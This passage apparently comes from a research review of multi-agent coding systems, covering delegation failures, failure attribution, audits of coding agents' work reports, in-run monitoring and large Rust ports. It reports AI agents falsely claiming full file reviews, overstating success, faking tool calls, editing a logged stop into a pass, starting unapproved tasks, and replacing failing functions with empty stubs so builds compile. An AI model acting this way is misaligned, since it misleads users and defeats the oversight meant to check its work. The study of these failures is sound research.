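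Giving each subagent its own copy of the repository doesn't protect files outside it. When Claude Code rebuilt the tool clog-cli, two subagents created test data in the same temporary folder. One deleted the other's files, and the second carried on with the wrong data without noticing. In another case, a subagent replaced the shared Git program, which changed the results of later experiments. Subagents need separate temporary folders to avoid the first problem and separate containers to avoid the second.

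### How each product delegates, and how it fails

The three products differ in how early, how widely and for how long they delegate. The times in this table are medians, as a share of the run. The last two rows are averages for hard tasks on LoopsBench, where delegation was heaviest. The Codex figures in those rows are calculated from the published averages for all three products.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
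|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent starts | 4.0% | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| Last subagent ends | 83.3% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Time with at least two subagents at work | 23.9% | 52.7% | 15.6% |
| Subagents started per task | 3.9 | 133.7 | 67.0 |
| Most subagents at work at once | 2.4 | 25.5 | 37.5 |

In 24.3% of its runs, Codex used subagents but never had two working at the same time. Claude Code's scripts start one group of subagents after another, often with reviews at the end, so the total number of subagents is much higher than the number working at once.

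These habits match the failures fairly well. In Claude Code, 39.8% of the instances involve an unbalanced workload, nearly always too much delegation. In Codex, 62.9% involve agents writing to the same or related files. Codex uses the fewest subagents, but its main agent keeps working while they run, so it can collide with even a single subagent. Kimi Code's main agent can't collide with its subagents while it waits, but it also can't step in when time is short, as the seqtk run showed.

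The most frequent failures are not necessarily the most harmful. Codex was the only product that solved more tasks overall with subagents than without, despite its many collisions. An agent can often repair a changed file when it finds one, but it can't recover after running out of time.

On average, products started 6.7 subagents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones, but LoopsBench accounts for most of this difference. Without it, the averages are about 6.3 and 6.9. The main exception is Claude Code on ProgramBench, which started 10.7 subagents on easy programs and 31.3 on hard ones. A hard task doesn't always have more parts that agents can do separately, because sometimes the difficulty is in one part that everything else has to wait for.

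### When delegation did better

Li and colleagues also studied 131 pairs of runs in which the same product did better with subagents than without them. In each pair, the run with subagents passed more tests, solved a task that the single agent had not, or finished at least a minute and at least 20% sooner without passing fewer tests. They found that subagents helped in three ways.

**Complementary work.** Kimi Code had to build justext, a library that extracts the main text from web pages. The main agent wrote the core algorithm while eight subagents prepared the other files and checks. The main agent then combined everything and ran the final tests. This run took 7.8 minutes and passed every test. A run without subagents also passed every test but took 12.2 minutes.

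**Alternative attempts.** Codex had to rebuild the environment for a programming game called Halite. The main agent and a subagent each wrote a version. The main agent then combined the subagent's better handling of the game map with its own better handling of communication with the players, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. In the run without subagents, the program didn't build and passed none, which makes the gain look larger than it would against a typical single-agent attempt.

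**Independent validation.** In a set of security exercises from LoopsBench, Codex had to recover a private key from digital signatures made with ECDSA, a scheme that needs a new secret number for every signature. If someone reuses a number, an attacker can calculate the private key, but only with the right modulus, which is a fixed property of the curve used. While the main agent was writing the whole set of exercises, a subagent working on the cryptography identified the modulus for the curve P-256. The main agent used it to make its key-recovery code more general, and the work passed all checks. Running as a single agent, Codex failed the task.

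This check supplied a specific fact early enough to be used. The reviewers in Foresight-SWE instead examined a finished patch, and the edits that followed broke some working code.

In another case of validation, a subagent found the right naming rule for table headers by checking the original version of the library that Codex was rebuilding. In the task of rebuilding the library unidecode, subagents proposed solutions based on two published versions, and the main agent chose the newer one. Both tasks were supposed to start from a written specification, and developers of new software have no published original to consult, so these two cases may overstate how much delegation helps in ordinary work.

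The researchers chose the pairs by their results, so the pairs can show how subagents help but not how often. Some of the pairs must also be due to luck, because each product attempted each task only once per mode. Scores vary enough between repeated runs that the run with subagents would sometimes score higher even if delegation had no effect.

### What changed since the 2025 taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier list of failures, drawn from seven systems that included ChatDev and MetaGPT. Most of the systems gave agents fixed roles, and the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor specification and system design, misalignment between agents (such as one agent ignoring what another told it), and inadequate verification (such as a verifier checking only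 that a program compiles). Six annotators took part, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

When the main agent divides the work itself, it can also leave part of it unassigned or start too many agents. A designer who sets the roles in advance, with one programmer and one tester, rules out both mistakes. The agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT also mostly take turns, so they seldom write to the same file at once. That is why failures involving shared files and merging, now the largest category, had no category of their own in 2025.

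Coding agents can still repeat steps when each has its own context. The four identical attempts at the Clipper task happened because each new subagent lacked the previous one's context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is therefore too optimistic about coding agents when it argues that three of the old failures, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, do not arise in this setup.

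The two studies' shares are not comparable, because Li and colleagues, in the newer study, labelled only failures of coordination. If an agent wrote a bug and its tests missed it, that didn't count unless delegation was involved. Declaring the whole task complete without checking it makes up only 2.2% of the newer study's instances, but that doesn't show that verification was a smaller problem than in the earlier study.

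Cemri and colleagues also redesigned some of the systems, with gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. In a fixed system, designers can correct a bad role once for all later runs. In current products, the main agent makes a new plan each time, so the closest equivalents are standing instructions and limits in the harness.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Reading a thousand transcripts by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers are trying to use models to find the step where a run went wrong. A common definition of that step is the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

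*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) tested methods for finding the step where a run went wrong, using 102 failed runs by coding agents that worked alone. The runs averaged 52 steps, and earlier methods found the exact step in 12% to 30% of them. The paper's own method, also called TrajAudit, starts from the failed test's error message and hides most tool output until the model requests it. It found the step in 52.0% of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and explained the error correctly in 52.9% and 45.9%, respectively.

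These were unusually simple failures. From 364 runs with clear tasks and fair tests, the researchers kept only those in which exactly one test failed, whereas the seqtk run failed 348 tests. They also excluded systems with several agents, because breakdowns in cooperation would have added further causes of failure.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such systems. Given the full record of a run and the correct answer to the task, the best method that only read the record identified the agent or component at fault in 65.9% of 220 failed runs and the step at fault in 30.3%. Step accuracy rose to 33.3% when the method could also rerun the system from a suspected step. It was about 17% when only the agents' outputs were available, without the instructions and messages they had received. A developer who keeps only the main agent's conversation has a similarly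 incomplete record, because it lacks the subagents' tool calls.

Naming the agent that caused a failure is a much weaker result than finding the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one set of runs but the right step in 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

Failures are hard to attribute partly because people disagree about which agent is responsible. Suppose a subagent writes a bug and the main agent misses it when testing the result. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the subagent is responsible, because correcting the bug would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the main agent, because the run could still have recovered until the main agent missed the bug. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a failed run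 can have several reasonable explanations and that attribution methods should return a set of them. For improving a harness, the explanation that blames the main agent's testing may be more useful, since better testing can catch other bugs too.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then introducing an error. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that such errors can be too easy to recognise. In 311 of these runs, a simple word-frequency classifier that looked at each step in isolation found the error every time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59% of them.

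On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the introduced errors but only 20.0% of the agents' own errors. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the introduced errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. High scores on introduced errors therefore don't reliably predict how well a method would diagnose a real run.

### From a label to a cause

Failure patterns also appear in the transcripts of successful runs, so a pattern found in a failed run may not be the reason it failed. Three of the runs that Li and colleagues use as examples passed every official test. One is the Codex run on Clipper in which files were overwritten. In another, Claude Code had finished translating a library but spent the last minutes waiting for a subagent it no longer needed. Cemri and colleagues also found that verification failures were frequent even in successful runs.

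The study's comparison runs are a further reason for caution. Its resolve rates imply that 650 of the 1,062 runs with subagents enabled failed. The same number of runs received a label, and although some of those succeeded, the two groups probably overlap heavily. Without subagents, the same products failed in 597 of 1,062 runs, so many of the labelled runs would probably have failed anyway.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what caused a failure needs an experiment in which the researcher restores the run to an earlier point, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the project, and 36.5% when they had to build on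 their own earlier work. The ChainSWE researchers controlled the starting code, so they could attribute the difference to that code.

Wang and colleagues did something similar for 30 of their labels. They corrected the labelled step and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but some agents might have succeeded on another attempt anyway. A second set of runs, resumed at the same point without the correction, would make the evidence stronger.

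A run restored from a saved state can also behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. In 20 of the 24 cases, the restored copies differed from the original run because the saved state didn't include the position of the random number generator. The copies of each state behaved identically to one another, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem.

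For seqtk, the experiment would restore the files and conversation as they were at minute 17.5. Half of the restored runs would continue unchanged, and in the other half the main agent would learn that it had 22.5 minutes left. Each version would need several runs, since a single pair could differ by chance.

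## Audits of what agents report about their own work

A main agent usually learns what a subagent did from the subagent's report. A new session relies on the previous session's notes, and a user who left an agent running overnight often reads only the final message. Each has to decide what to accept, check or build on without having seen the work.

Agents readily repeat what a subagent reports. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models summarise documents with the help of a subagent, and replaced one main claim in the subagent's summary with a false one. The models repeated the false claim in their own answers 40.1% of the time on average, and rarely warned the user of a conflict. The main agent never saw the document, so it could judge the claim only by what it already knew. When the models answered questions about a long document, the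 rate was 94.7%. Telling the models to verify the subagent's output reduced the problem. None of these tasks involved writing software.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. The overall rate of such problems fell over time, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share doesn't show whether inaccurate reports became more common.

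### Comparing claims with the record

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's own records support. They drew on SWE-chat, a collection of conversations with coding agents that developers of public projects chose to share. They started with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate reporting, and kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem.

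For each claim, the researchers read the original request, the agent's commands and the output, and noted where the claim departed from the evidence. They used a later check only if it concerned the same thing in the same state, because the code might have changed in between. They classified 339 claims and left another 56 unresolved because the records were insufficient. Two authors coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.76.

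| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent announces that a form now uses dropdowns, but part of the page still has text boxes. |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 open to-do items when the folder holds ten. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presents an untested guess about why audio is silent as the established cause. |
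| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reports that a fix is running in production, but the health check was for the old version. |

A few claims belong to two categories. In the largest category, agents reported work that was partly missing (110 claims), promised behaviour that failed under some condition (71), or treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked (56).

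These shares cover only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they would miss a wrong technical explanation that nobody questioned. To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't tested it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%): 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working in public, so the rate in company projects could be quite different.

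In the challenged cases, dealing with the problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Some of that effort went into finishing work the agent had reported as done.

### Real actions and broader claims

Most of the overstated reports described work the agent had actually done. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding agent OpenCode and tested whether it would start. The test used a mock client in place of the real service and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next try.

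Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch that the pull request was not tracking, so the pull request did not include the requested change. A third agent ran a linter, a program that checks code for common faults, and filtered the output down to the line showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. It reported "All clean", although the linter can print the same line when it has found errors.

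The tests had passed and the commit existed, so a reviewer who checked only those facts would have missed the problem. To find it, the reviewer would have had to check whether the evidence covered the result the agent claimed. This check is harder to automate because it requires reading the claim, the request and the record together.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this. It gives GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the transcript up to that point, and has it test each checkable claim using the categories above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

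| Method | Unfaithful claims found | False alarms | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 | 42 | 93.1% |
| Simple question | 289 of 484 | 78 | 80.4% |

The counts are calculated from the published rates for 2,356 claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims contain at most 148 of the 484, so the 57 reports with three or more contain over two thirds.

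Some of the false alarms were overly strict. FaithDetector flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had generated a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it. The researchers also warn that their own labels may share errors with the detector. The method needs the full transcript, which a main agent doesn't normally receive from its subagents, so the harness would have to run the check.

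### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Checking whether an agent opened a file is easier than checking whether a fix works. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review 100 to 519 files in each of five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. They also prompted the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the context window of every commercial model tested.

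The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool output, including a subagent's. Under this lenient criterion, agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent had told the user. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, the classification was the same every time for 91.1% of the reports.

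| Model | Opened every file | False claim of a full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
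| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews. Overall, 80.4% of those reviews were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Gemini refused the three code scenarios, so its figures are based on 40 runs instead of 100.

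Some agents claimed to have done far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all of them in full. Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not disclose that it had never opened 85 of them. Agents could always have disclosed what they had not read, and sometimes they did. In one run, Claude Opus 5 listed the proofs it had read line by line and said the main gap in its review was the 113 proofs in one folder that it had not read.

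The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore measure what these agents do on long, tedious reviews, not on coding tasks in general.

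### Reviews that agents had to delegate

The same study tested whether delegation leads to more accurate reports. Each of six models did every review 20 times when told to use subagents for substantial parts of it and 20 times when told not to use any, for 600 runs in each setting.

| Outcome | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 258 runs (43.0%) | 405 runs (67.5%) |
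| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews, in which some files were never opened, so users were less likely to receive a misleading report. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the agent rarely told the user. Agents admitted the gap in 12 of 195 incomplete reviews with subagents, compared with 66 of 342 without them.

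The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models already misled the user in nearly all their incomplete reviews. It doesn't prove that delegating makes an agent less candid, because the reviews left incomplete with subagents may have been a different mix from those left incomplete without them. One possible reason for the rise is that a main agent receives its subagents' summaries but not the list of files they opened. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

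In one better run, Claude Fable 5 chose to delegate, and six subagents read all 221 files between them. The main agent then checked every serious finding against the source code, told the user it had done so, and reported all four planted defects.

### Completion claims in AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents ran in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek V4 models or Qwen3.6. The researchers compared each of 61 final reports with the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received during development. They called a report unsupported only if those records contradicted it, not merely because the agent's work failed the hidden tests.

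The agent claimed completion in 40 of the 61 reports, and nine of those claims were unsupported. In the other 21, it admitted partial completion or failure, and the researchers found no contradiction in any of them. If the nine unsupported reports had been distributed at random among the 61, all nine would have been completion claims about 1.6% of the time. Admissions are also harder to contradict because they claim less, but a user can probably still believe an agent that says its work is unfinished.

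The remaining 31 completion claims do not show that the software worked. Most of the agents that claimed success had nothing in their records that contradicted the claim, but the 50 attempts to build a new agent averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases.

Several of the unsupported reports concerned the wrong version of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round of work, but the benchmark had selected the third-round version, which lacked them. In another unsupported report, Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete, with every citation matching a source, even though the feedback one round earlier had reported no matching citations.

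### False, overstated and mistaken reports

Suppose an agent adds discount codes to a shop and writes that all 24 pricing tests pass. If it never ran them, the statement is false. If they did pass and the agent adds that customers can now use the codes at checkout, it has overstated a true result, because the tests never touched the checkout page. It can also make an honest mistake if, for example, the test for expired codes passes only because the code in it is misspelt, so the shop would reject it even if it hadn't expired. The agent then reports the test result correctly but is wrong about what it shows.

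Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, recorded mistaken reports by Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, on small projects with a one-page file of rules. One rule was to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and another was to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the keys even though the tasks hadn't asked for them. In 11 of 36 steps, it declared in its final message that the work was finished and every test passed, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests that Codex had added itself did pass. The 11 steps come from only four projects, because later steps inherited the earlier code.

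Dhuri labels these reports over-claims, but Smyth and colleagues would not, because the agent had done what it reported doing. Differences like this make the headline rates hard to compare. The share of misleading or unsupported reports was 37% in the SWE-chat sample, 55% across all the main file-review runs, and 15% in AgentSWE. The SWE-chat study counts any unsupported claim in ordinary work, the file reviews were chosen to be tedious, and AgentSWE counts only direct contradictions.

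Comparing an agent's report with the transcript can catch a false statement and often an overstated one, but not a mistake that the agent also made in its tests. Catching that takes a better test or a person who knows what the software should do.

None of these audits establishes intent. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in a way that doesn't require inferring intent, and Dhuri also declines to infer it. In the SWE-chat cases, an agent's admission shows that it could find the problem when challenged, not that it knew about the problem when it wrote the report. Qwen3.6 had the feedback about its citations in its context, but a model can fail to use information it has been given.

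Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since a grader who can't check the work may prefer a confident report to a candid one. They didn't test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and trained later models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that training, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

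### A report that carries its evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent attach to each important claim the version of the code it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the discount codes, such a report might look like this:

| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pricing code rejects a discount code from the start of its end date. A code that ends on 30 June stops working on 30 June. |
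| Command | `pytest tests/test_discounts.py` |
| Result | 24 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped |
| Version tested | Commit 4f2a91c, with no edits since |
| Not checked | The checkout page in a browser; customers in other time zones |

Agents usually write a shorter report, such as "Discount codes now work and all tests pass." The longer version shows the user that nobody has tried the checkout page. Its version line guards against the error in GPT-5.6 Sol's report, where the agent delivered a file it had not run. Including the full result would have helped in the linter case, where the agent cut the output down to one reassuring line.

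The precise claim may be the most valuable part, because a user who wanted the code to work through 30 June can spot the misunderstanding immediately, even though every test passes.

Having the harness fill in the command, result and version would be safer, because an agent can get them wrong or make them up. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, which investigated the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts.

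Nobody has yet shown that reports like this lead people or main agents to better decisions. Yang and colleagues present theirs as a proposal and leave testing its effect on readers to future work. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave agents a form for requesting help when something outside their control blocked a repair. With the form and instructions for using it, the share of final reports that named the obstacle and cited output the agent had actually seen rose by 37.7 percentage points.

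GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of the forms. In its ratings, nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully explain what the agent had already done and verified. The form's questions covered the obstacle, the attempted remedies and the help required, and the researchers recommend adding questions about finished and unfinished work. Because a model rated the forms, the result doesn't show whether they would have helped a person handle the problem better.

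Models can also misdescribe evidence they have been given. Gao gave two models recorded test results and asked what the results established. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but only 95 of 128 answers also got the facts right and stayed within what the tests covered. So a main agent could overstate a subagent's careful report when passing it on to the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest evaluating reports separately from the work by keeping the code and records fixed and comparing an overstated report, an accurate one, and one that hedges everything. The hedged report matters because an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to claim almost nothing, leaving the user to rediscover what already works.

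## Records from real software projects

Few records of real projects include a comparison run. Meta's is an exception, because the company ran a randomised trial among its own developers.

### Correcting an agent while it works

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that thousands of Meta's developers use from their code editor. They used a model to label about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary work, and it flagged misbehaviour in 29% of them.

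| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow the user's instructions | 16.0% |
| It repeatedly called tools wrongly | 14.0% |
| It made changes that nobody had asked for | 6.6% |
| It got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Some runs had several problems. The rates are approximate because the researchers required at least 80%, not all, of the positive labels from the model that labeled the runs to be right. A stronger coding model helped with only some of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs against 18.7%), but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

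Wink is a second process in which a model reads the record of the run so far every few steps while the agent keeps working. If the model detects one of the four problems, the harness adds a short correction, hidden from the developer, to the agent's conversation. In one run, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code by hand. The correction specified the tool and its settings, and the agent followed it.

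A model also judged whether agents recovered, by reading the 15 steps after each correction. It counted a recovery if the problem had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress, so an agent could recover and still deliver faulty code. By this standard, agents recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 runs with one correction and in 79.1% of 5,360 runs with several. The researchers checked some of these verdicts by hand and confirmed about 86% of the recoveries. That would lower the single-correction rate to about 78%, unless the judge also missed some recoveries.

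Some of these agents would have recovered anyway. Corrections sometimes arrived late, and the agent had already got past the problem by itself.

The randomised trial is better evidence of what Wink achieved. Meta switched Wink on for half of the traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. These savings are worth having across thousands of developers, but they are far smaller than you would expect from a 90% recovery rate, partly because most runs had no problem to correct. The trial didn't measure whether the finished code worked.

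### Reviewers that seldom approve

Wink corrects an agent's behavior. Other projects use subagents to review what the agent has written, and their records show that the reviewers nearly always object.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did almost all of the work in September and October 2026. Some of the pieces were programs, such as a numerical solver in Fortran, and five were written works (books, a research dossier and a research paper). The agent first wrote a decision record, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and a person had to approve each document before the next stage. A reviewing subagent checked each document against a fixed list of possible defects.

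The reviewer had instructions to expect no problems most of the time, but it reported problems in all but 5 of 111 reviews. Those reviews contained 508 findings, 75 of which it considered serious enough to block the work. The most common of these concerned technical claims without evidence, vague criteria for success, and checks that nobody could run as written. Abdo and Brom didn't establish which findings were real defects, so we can't calculate the reviewer's false-alarm rate. But a reviewer that objects 95% of the time gives the main agent little help in telling a sound document from a poor one.

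The main agent also requested far more reviews than the workflow required. In the three projects with full transcripts, repeat reviews used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty repeat reviews followed a review that had found no blocking problems, and six of those thirty then found a blocking problem in the revised document. The revisions may have introduced these problems, or the earlier reviews may have missed them.

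The reviewer was supposed to judge each document without seeing the main agent's opinion of it. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, the main agent added commentary, such as a claim that it had already fixed the problems found earlier. A fresh session doesn't remove the main agent's influence on the reviewer if the main agent writes the reviewer's instructions.

Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes a subagent's finding that was clearly wrong. Jas is a vector drawing program that Hickey built alone in the evenings during April and May 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. One version uses SwiftUI, Apple's framework for building interfaces, in which a programmer marks an object differently depending on whether a view owns it or receives it from elsewhere. The subagent reported that one view used the wrong marker, but the marker was correct because another file created the object and passed it to the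 view. Accepting the correction would have introduced a regression.

Subagents made this mistake often enough for Hickey to save a standing instruction for Claude to trace where such an object comes from before acting on a report about it. Subagents were more useful for narrow searches, such as listing every place where the code uses a name. Hickey also learned to read the code changes after a subagent's work, because its summary described the intended changes.

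### Rules that agents enforce on themselves

In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the main agent gave each task to a new subagent with a list of the files it could change. After each group of tasks, the main agent had to compare the project's files with an earlier inventory and stop if anything outside those lists had changed.

It reported such a change in 11 of 247 checks and stopped because of the change in four. A cloud-storage program had caused three of those stops by touching files in the background. The fourth was for files left over from a syntax check that a subagent had run unprompted. In three other cases, the main agent noted a reason and carried on. In two more, the work stopped only because a task had failed its own verification. In another, the main agent deleted the stray files without asking, then paused for the authors. In the remaining case, it recorded a stop and, seconds later,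 ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the main agent continued.

The subagents mostly kept to their files. We can't tell whether the list caused this, because Abdo and Brom had no comparison runs without it. The weak point was the main agent, which ran the check, judged the result and decided whether the rule applied.

People had to catch some of the agents' mistakes. While revising a technical book, the main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace them and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved these tasks. Within two minutes, the main agent edited the tasks and started the work without asking, and the authors later had to order it to put the old figures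 back. In the same book, a subagent noted in four separate tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The main agent only copied each note into its log, and the authors found the problem themselves when they read the chapter.

The log was more useful for resuming work. Agents read the task checkboxes and earlier entries to resume work on the book over eight rounds in 15 days, and on a video-analysis program over nine rounds in six days. This worked even though some sessions had run out of context and continued from a summary.

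Abdo and Brom suggest that software should run the checks and impose the stops, though they have not tested this. They cite a study of scientific programming by Dhruv and colleagues (2026) that supports the idea. In that study, loops between a writing agent and a reviewing agent stayed within their limits when code enforced those limits, but one loop whose limit appeared only in the prompt ran for 67 rounds instead of 30.

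Automated approval can also make a project's merge record look better than it is. Abdo and Brom cite Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026), a 12-week study of a financial technology startup that had begun requiring someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A count of accepted pull requests would not distinguish these 71 from merges that a person had judged.

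### Two ports to Rust

The best-known large projects of 2026 had more money, more agents and better tests than these everyday examples. The table gives the main figures for four of the large projects.

| Project | Size | Time | Cost of the models | What did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Compiler test suites, real programs, and the GCC compiler |
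| Music program, March | One browser application | About 4 hours | $124 | A judging agent that used the program in a browser |
| Bun, ported in May | About 1 million lines added | 11 days | About $165,000 | The original's test suite, the Rust compiler and reviewing agents |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime, September | Over 800,000 lines | About 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | Automated tests and human review |

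Model use for the three larger projects cost between 15 and 20 cents per line of code, excluding the salaries of the people who prepared and supervised the work.

Bun is a tool that runs, tests and packages JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

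Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then turned the result into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

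The reviewers caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection a moment later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. Sumner doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewers raised, and he made no port without them for comparison, so we know that they found real bugs but not how much they improved the result.

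Twice, Sumner also noticed a problem across many agents and changed the instructions for all of them. About two minutes into the full translation, some agents ran Git commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work, so he had to forbid those commands. Later, when he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comments to justify it, and within hours the agents stopped making such workarounds.

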